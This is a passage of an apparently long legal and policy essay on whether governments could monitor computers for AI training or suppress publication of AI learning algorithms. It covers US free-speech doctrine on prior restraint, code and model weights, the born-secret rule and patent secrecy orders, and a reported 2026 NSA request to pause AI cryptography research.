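Governments have never monitored private computers to detect AI training, but they have tried to have them searched for images of child abuse. In client-side scanning, software on a phone or computer checks the owner's pictures or messages before the device encrypts and sends them. The software turns each picture into a short code, or fingerprint, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. It then compares this code with the fingerprints of known illegal images and reports any match. To find new images, or adults grooming children in messages, it needs an AI model that estimates how suspicious the material is, which is much less reliable than matching fingerprints.

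Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021 for photos stored in iCloud. It would have alerted Apple only after about 30 matches, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, researchers had produced different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022. Security researchers had also warned that a government could add political images to the list without users being able to notice.

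Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms if it checks enough innocent people. German federal police received roughly 206,000 reports in 2024, mostly from companies scanning their own services, and found that nearly half described nothing criminal under German law. Each report exposed someone's private pictures or messages to a stranger.

The European Commission proposed a regulation in May 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to search for abuse material, including on encrypted services, which in practice would have needed client-side scanning. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. A few months later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian order to weaken encryption. The member states' governments failed for three years to agree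 on their own position. Denmark, which was leading the talks, dropped compulsory scanning in October 2025 after Germany refused to support it.

In November 2025 the governments agreed on a text that let companies continue scanning voluntarily and asked the Commission to consider after three years whether compulsory scanning was necessary. That text became their starting point for negotiations with Parliament. Compulsory scanning could not win enough support, even though almost everyone shared the proposal's aim and there was a list of known images to search for.

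A scanner for AI training would have a harder task, because no list of fingerprints exists for a method that nobody has discovered yet. It would have to classify unfamiliar programs, as the grooming detectors classify unfamiliar conversations. Suppose it monitored 100 million computers, ten of which were training a banned model, and wrongly flagged only one innocent computer in 10,000. Even if it caught all ten, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent computers, and investigators would have to examine the private files of roughly a thousand innocent people for each offender.

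## Banning the publication of learning algorithms

A ban on publishing learning algorithms aims to ensure that nobody knows how to write a forbidden program, so that governments would not need to search private computers for it. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains such a ban. In the United States, it would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The conflict would be sharpest over ordinary scientific papers, which may be what a government would most want to suppress.

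### What the draft treaty would ban

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, methods for training outside monitored buildings, and better AI chips or better ways of making them. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

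The article extends beyond deep learning. Besides brain-inspired AI, Scher and colleagues want to be able to add genetic algorithms (which improve programs by mutation and selection) and the older kind of AI that programmers write as explicit rules. They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers towards methods it doesn't cover. They also think large efficiency gains are possible, because today's models need far more data than people do.

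A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could do Banned work, and governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

Scher and colleagues say penalties should be proportionate, but they cite the prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They think governments could start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

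Officials could also change which research is restricted. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, including a decision to lift a ban, so an American who wanted to publish might need the Chinese government's consent.

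A treaty banning the publication of learning algorithms could not take away an American's constitutional rights, because the Constitution overrides treaties, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Congress would have to pass a law to enforce the ban, and courts would review whether that law is constitutional, as they would for any other law.

### Stopping speech before publication

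American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a judge had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. Anyone the paper had defamed could sue afterwards, but the state could not silence it in advance. The Court allowed some exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

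In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. It held little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification, in a short unsigned opinion, so lawyers rely on the justices' separate opinions. Justice Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice Brennan required a danger comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, and accepted that the government might be able to block information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime. Several justices also noted that Congress had passed no law authorising courts to block publication. An Act of Congress banning AI research would at least provide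 a law of that kind.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Aaron Scher is also the lead author of the MIRI draft, so this is unlikely to be a hostile reading. Mark and Scher think the government's defence could depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper on efficient training might pose an irreparable threat, because nobody can withdraw a published idea. It would be difficult to show that the threat is direct and immediate, because readers would still have to write the code, gather data and train a model before it could hurt anyone.

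Courts are more willing to accept licensing if it comes with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and said that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect it. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

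Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system for releasing AI models could pass on this basis. The MIRI draft's articles on research lack these safeguards, since they provide no tribunal and set no deadline for the technical body's answers. Congress could add a deadline and a court hearing in the law implementing the treaty. But if a judge then let an author publish banned research, the United States would break the treaty.

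The government could instead prosecute authors after publication. This would avoid the rules on prior restraint, but the law would still single out speech for its content, so courts would normally apply strict scrutiny. The government would have to prove that the ban served a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

### Computer code in court

Researchers often publish code with their papers, and it is less clear how far the First Amendment protects code. Three appeals courts considered the question around 2000, and the Third Circuit re-examined their reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

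The first case began when the United States still regulated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed a government licence to publish a paper about it and its source code, the text that programmers write and read. Bernstein complained that the rules prevented him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it in journals. Article VIII would restrict AI researchers in much the same way.

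In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It also held that the licence rule was a prior restraint and lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman*. The dissenting judge regarded the code as a tool for building an encryption machine. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

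Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court would consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government had justified its rule. It chose intermediate scrutiny as the test, which requires a rule to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas without burdening much more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

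The government's position won under that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer sends it to another, even in the compiled form meant for machines, but didn't extend this to commands a person gives a computer. The court upheld the federal ban on distributing such programs because the ban concerned their ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of what they might teach a reader.

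That reasoning would do little to defend a research ban. The DVD law's purpose did not depend on anyone being able to read the program, whereas a ban on publishing learning algorithms would be meant to stop people from learning them. A court would probably see the ban as suppressing information and apply the stricter test.

The Third Circuit's case concerned computer files for printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a gun manufacturer's licence, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes them, sued. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that people who claim First Amendment protection for code must first show that they are using it to express something. A court should consider:

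- the technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or compiled code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

If code is purely functional and has no expressive purpose or use, the First Amendment doesn't cover it, and the government doesn't have to satisfy either level of scrutiny. The court rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. It said that robbing a bank might be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. The judges never decided whether the gun files were speech, because the company had listed the types of file without explaining what they communicated and had turned down a chance to add the details.

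Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless considers the ruling helpful to technology companies because it confirms that code can qualify for protection. Defense Distributed disagrees, and its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to follow the approach in *Junger* and accept that code is speech before considering what it does. The petition objects that the new test makes people explain their code in technical detail before the case has properly begun. It also notes that a federal court in Florida adopted the five considerations about two weeks after the ruling.

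New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices then requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

### From a paper to a set of weights

Suppose a researcher discovers how to train a powerful AI system on a gaming computer. The researcher could publish the discovery in four forms.

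| Form | Who can read it | Likely protection in American courts |
|---|---|---|
| Paper explaining the algorithm | Anyone with the training | Very strong |
| Source code | Programmers | Strong if people use it to share ideas, weaker if the law targets only what it does |
| Compiled code | Mainly computers | Weak unless programmers use it to communicate |
| Trained weights | Computers; people can't read them as text | Disputed, probably the weakest |

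A paper describing a learning algorithm is ordinary scientific speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research, but think courts might protect a company's research somewhat less. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom by name. Source code that accompanies a paper also has a good claim to protection, even under the Third Circuit's test. Most AI training code is in Python, which engineers read and discuss, and other researchers need the code to check the results.

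The claim is weaker for compiled code, which a computer can run but few people can follow. A programmer who sent it to a colleague for study could cite *Corley*, but someone who offered it to the public as a finished product would have little to support the claim in a court that follows the Third Circuit. Weights are even less like ordinary writing, because nobody writes them.

The bans that are easiest to defend in court may be the least useful. Publishing the weights of one of today's largest models saves other people an enormous training bill. But the brain-like software that Steven Byrnes has in mind might need so little training that people who had the paper could write the code and produce their own weights on a small cluster. Banning the other three forms would be much easier to defend, but would delay these people only until they got the program working.

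That delay could still be valuable, because a well-tuned program would save other groups much of the three years that Byrnes allows for making a new method efficient. How much a government would gain by suppressing the paper therefore depends on how hard the method is to implement. If a competent group could implement it from a few pages, controls on code and weights would achieve little.

### The dispute over weights

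Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion, noting that engineers discuss their training algorithms but not a model's individual weights. They compare AI software to the plans for a skyscraper, where the building's appearance may be expressive but its lift shafts are not.

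Mark and Scher also liken weights to compiled code, and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect compiled code in *Bernstein*. But according to the Third Circuit, the *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on compiled code, because it had no evidence about how people used such code to communicate. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent against protecting weights than they suggest.

People who consider model weights to be speech usually emphasise what language models produce. An article in Lawfare argues that laws against creating or sharing language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. It doesn't extend this argument to systems built to play Go or predict how proteins fold. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if a model's output had no protection, the government could dictate what it must include as well as what it can't.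 The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the US government, argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing and using open models.

In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reply that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Mark and Scher accept part of this. They doubt courts will give a model rights of its own, but they think a person who writes with a model's help is still speaking, even if the result isn't quite what the person meant. American law also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post.

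Even if a model's output is speech, its weights may not be, just as a newspaper is speech but a printing press is a machine. The means of printing still get some protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it singled out the press. If courts treated weights similarly, the government could restrict a model because it helps people make weapons, but not because it criticises the president. This compromise fits the existing cases better than either full protection or none, and it would allow the licensing of dangerous models.

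Lawyers may soon have to test these arguments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants to find the best cases for showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and asks who besides the AI companies would have standing to bring them (quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

### How the government could defend a ban on papers

The government's most useful precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law bans giving training or expert advice to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist organisations. American activists wanted to teach two of these groups how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could forbid this teaching, because it might free up a group's resources or make the group look legitimate. The majority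 did not require proof that the teaching would cause an attack, and it gave weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive about national security. A government could ask for the same deference about AI.

But the law in *Holder* covered only help given in coordination with a listed group, and the Court warned that it was not approving limits on independent speech. A researcher who posts a paper publicly isn't coordinating with any such group. The precedent would better support a narrow rule against training a hostile government's AI team.

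The government could also argue that the paper helps people commit crimes. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends someone to use the lesson for a violent crime. Liability in both examples depends on what the speaker intended or knew. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers, and few AI researchers mean to help anyone break the law. The paper would also have to assist an actual crime. The MIRI draft lets people train small models without approval, so a paper on an efficient algorithm might help them do something legal unless the government had already lowered its limits.

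The argument from catastrophe doesn't depend on the author's intentions. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that no government would accept such a risk from nuclear power. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design, though the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

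The strength of this argument depends on whether a court will let the size of a danger make up for its uncertainty. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of the harm, discounted by its improbability, and upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders. By that formula, even a small chance of extinction would justify almost any restriction. But the formula had let the government imprison people over a revolution that was nowhere near happening, and the Court later moved away from it. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if their advocacy is intended and likely to cause it imminently. *Brandenburg* wasn't about technical information, so it doesn't settle the question for algorithms, but it makes a return to the older formula less likely. Even under the *Dennis* formula, the government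 would have to show how much one paper added to the danger, and the survey figure describes the risk from the whole field.

Vague wording would be a further problem. The Third Circuit found New Jersey's gun law clear enough because it named a type of file and what someone could do with it. Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computing needs. An author whose method cuts the computing needed for training by 10% could not be sure whether it was restricted. Congress could set a number, such as halving the computing needed, but measuring the saving would often require running the experiments that the law was meant to prevent.

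The government would also have trouble with timing. Before anyone found an efficient algorithm, a judge could point out that chip controls still worked and were less restrictive than censorship. The government's case would be much stronger after the discovery, but an order would come too late once the author had posted the paper online. The government would have its best chance between discovery and publication, but only if it already knew what the researcher had found.

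## Classifying research done outside government

To stop a researcher from publishing a dangerous algorithm, officials would have to learn of it in time and have the legal power to keep it secret. American presidents designed the classification system for the government's own secrets, so it gives officials little power over privately funded research. Congress has added powers over nuclear information and over inventions in patent applications. In other fields, agencies have mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. In 2026, for example, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked AI companies to stop studying how to break codes.

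### What officials can ordinarily classify

Classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can describe the damage. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. The secrecy normally ends within 25 years, with exceptions for information such as the identities of spies.

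The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. A proof that a mathematician produces with private money meets none of these conditions, so officials cannot classify it, however dangerous it is. The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

Researchers lose much of this protection if they accept a government contract that requires secrecy. An AI company working with an intelligence agency might agree to such terms, which would bind the company and its staff but not an outsider who later made the same discovery.

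### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, goes much further. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy. The only exception is data the government has chosen to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it and it doesn't matter who thought of it.

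Read literally, the Act covers a physicist who works out a new bomb design alone at home. If the physicist had reason to believe that the information would harm the United States or help a foreign country, telling anyone would be a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

The government has rarely used the Act against private research. In one case, in 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of the Australian company Silex's method for enriching uranium with lasers.

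A similar law for AI would be harder to write. Few people design nuclear weapons, and the designs have almost no other use. But a method for training a powerful model on a gaming computer might also improve translation software or medical imaging, and a student who found it could possess secret information without knowing it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The only major court test of the born-secret rule is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of the debate over weapons but did not stop other countries from getting them. He had no security clearance, but he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to ignite its fusion fuel by reading encyclopaedias and other public sources, touring weapons factories, and interviewing scientists.

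*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish the result. Its editors sent the Department of Energy material from the article to check for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March 1979 and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read it, but they could not discuss it with the editors they were defending.

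Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He thought publishing it came close to the exception for publishing troop movements in *Near v. Minnesota*. Unlike the Pentagon Papers, the article contained technical information about a weapon, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed an injunction.

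The judge then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have any rights to protect. Like the formula in *Dennis*, this reasoning would appeal to anyone who wants to restrict AI research.

The government's position weakened over the following months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials said someone had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. An appeals court heard the case in September. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, had described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator and sent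 copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

No higher court decided whether Congress can classify information that a private person works out from public sources, and a trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case also didn't settle how much of the information must already be public before the secrecy ends. Nobody went to prison over the article or the letter, so the criminal penalties remain untested against independent writers.

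Morland's readers would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard, while a reader of a paper on brain-like AI might need only a computer. If the method worked as feared, Warren's argument would apply more strongly to that paper than to the article he blocked. But Warren was dealing with a weapon that several countries had already tested, under a law that had existed for decades. A judge asked to block an AI paper today would have no such law and would have to rely on predictions of what the algorithm could do.

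### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep inventions described in patent applications secret. The Patent Office normally publishes the detailed descriptions that inventors must submit, but it first lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents must impose a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office can't publish the application or grant the patent until the order ends. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison.

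The Act covers inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for. Officials call orders covering such inventions "John Doe" orders. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, considers them constitutionally suspect because they restrict what private people can say. As of 2013, it knew of no inventor who had challenged one in court on those grounds (Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

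Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show a sharp rise in new orders.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the NSA requested two. The agencies don't release their criteria, so outsiders can't tell how many of the inventions involve AI. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543 and the number of new John Doe orders, which go to private inventors, at 18. The number of new John Doe orders varies a good deal. In 2018, it was 43 of the 85 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

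PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* explains that an order lasts one year but the office can renew it for another year at a time. The Act sets no limit on renewals. In 2024 the government rescinded only about one order for every 150 in effect when the year began. An inventor can ask the Commissioner to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Patent Office, but neither is independent of the government. Inventors can also claim compensation from the agency that wanted the secrecy and sue if it offers too little, but compensation doesn't allow them to publish.

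The Act's main weakness for AI research is that it depends on a patent application. Companies patent some of their algorithms, and an agency could suppress those. But if a researcher posts a paper online without applying for a patent, the Patent Office has nothing to inspect.

### The NSA and university cryptographers

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. Until the 1970s it faced little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that let two people who had never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Within a year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had turned the idea into RSA, a system that much of the internet later relied on.

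In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' society that published much of this work. He warned that presenting it at an international conference might break the arms-export rules that Daniel Bernstein later fought in court. Meyer didn't mention the NSA in his letter, and the agency said he had acted on his own. The letter led MIT to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper for a while. It also led Hellman to present his students' results himself at the conference, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could protect a professor more easily than a student.

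The following year, the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and on four inventors of a cheap voice scrambler. Officials lifted Davida's order within about two months, after his university's chancellor protested, and the inventors' order within about six. Justice Department lawyers had meanwhile concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when they stopped private scientists from sharing ideas about cryptography.

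The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, began looking for a compromise. The American Council on Education convened a study group of academics and NSA representatives, which agreed on one in 1981. Cryptographers would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and authors remained free to publish. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

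Many cryptographers took part, and the agency objected to few papers. But the scheme did not bind other parts of government. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli scientists who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. They had already presented the work at conferences, and officials withdrew the order after cryptographers complained. The scheme also could not stop someone who didn't want to cooperate. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

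Voluntary review can slow publication with little burden, provided that it does not depend on keeping a secret from a determined colleague. If anyone could run a learning algorithm at home, one leak might be enough to make the review useless.

### Reagan's directive on fundamental research

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel studied whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American universities. It found that universities accounted for little of the technology the Soviets had acquired, and recommended strict secrecy for a few subjects and openness for the rest. President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed on 21 September 1985.

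The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If the government funds such research at a university or laboratory and wants to control the results for security reasons, it must classify the work. It can restrict unclassified results only where a statute provides for it. Officials must therefore decide whether to classify the work before they award the grant, which lets the university refuse a secret project.

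George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed NSDD-189 in 2001 and the Defense Department did so in 2010, and universities still rely on it. But a president can revoke it without asking Congress. The directive also gives little protection to AI companies, because they mostly fund their own research and because it excludes work whose results businesses ordinarily keep to themselves. Under the directive, a university laboratory with a federal grant has a better claim to publish an efficient algorithm than Google or OpenAI does.

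### The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

The NSA's disagreement with outside cryptographers resumed in 2026. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

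The *New York Times* reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, and wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Reports conflict on when this happened and who complied. VandeHei considers it unclear whether every company paused. A Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that all three did. One says Anthropic had been holding off since October, and both say Google's research nearly stopped in November. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places OpenAI's pause in November too, but dates the order to halt to the first days of December. That date can't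 be right if Anthropic stopped in October at the agency's request. Newspapers revealed the request in early December, and Faisal also puts the request itself weeks earlier.

The companies have not publicly confirmed a pause. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They wrote in the present tense about testing their models' ability to break codes, so some of that work may have continued in the small teams that the NSA wanted.

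Officials described the danger in different ways. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The statements are compatible if the weaknesses make future attacks easier but don't yet let anyone read protected messages. This reading fits the companies' plans to move in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, to encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses.

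The NSA is now considering tighter rules. According to Reuters, people in the AI industry might need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Commercial users would also find it harder to use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

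Existing law does not seem to support a general clearance requirement. The classification order doesn't cover privately owned mathematics, the Atomic Energy Act concerns nuclear data, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. The government could write the requirement into contracts with the companies or ask Congress for a new law. Compulsory review before publication would resemble the 1981 scheme, but without the author's right to publish regardless of the result. No report mentions an appeal committee like the one cryptographers had then, or an end date for the pause.

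*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination with the government and accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people use, but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company selling encryption products, argues that cryptography became strong because researchers kept trying to break it in public, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument with approval, which suggests they were less happy with the pause than their cooperation implied.

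Other critics doubt that the NSA could succeed. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One Reuters source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, so Chinese laboratories could have made up most of that lead if they kept working on cryptography. Soghoian added that the NSA both attacks and defends codes, so outsiders can't know which side of the agency is making the decisions. An agency that learned of a new weakness first could use it for spying before anyone repaired it.

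Goldwasser's case for continuing the research applies only partly to learning algorithms. When researchers find a weak cipher, everyone can replace it, so early discovery helps the defenders. Nobody has a comparable fix for a method that makes dangerous AI cheap to train. The doubt about foreign competitors does apply, and an algorithm that needs little hardware would be even harder to keep inside one country.

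### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials may urge people, even forcefully, not to publish something, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to get censorship they could not lawfully order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer later visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the titles. The distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, partly because nobody got a hearing before the books were withdrawn from sale.

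The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its other violations if it stopped doing business with the gun lobby. The justices unanimously allowed the lawsuit to continue. They considered the words and tone of her message, her power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

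By those measures, the published accounts of the NSA's request show persuasion more than coercion. The companies brought their findings to the government themselves, and no report describes a threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The NSA also doesn't regulate the companies the way Vullo regulated Lloyd's.

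Yet the companies have reasons to fear refusing. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told staff that this wasn't the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Anthropic had just withdrawn two models because of a Commerce Department directive. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role in reviewing them to a secret regulatory regime. A company that expects to need approval for its next model may treat a polite request as an order. If an official linked that approval to the request, even indirectly, the case would look much more like *Vullo*.

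A lawsuit would still be difficult. The companies are in the best position to sue, but they may prefer good relations with the government. Their employees have no constitutional right to use an employer's computers for research the employer has stopped. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the findings would have to prove that government pressure, rather than the company's own caution, kept them unpublished. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs accused the government of pressing social media companies to remove the plaintiffs' posts, and they lost because they could not show that kind of link. Damages are also hard to win. A federal appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

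## Excluding researchers by nationality

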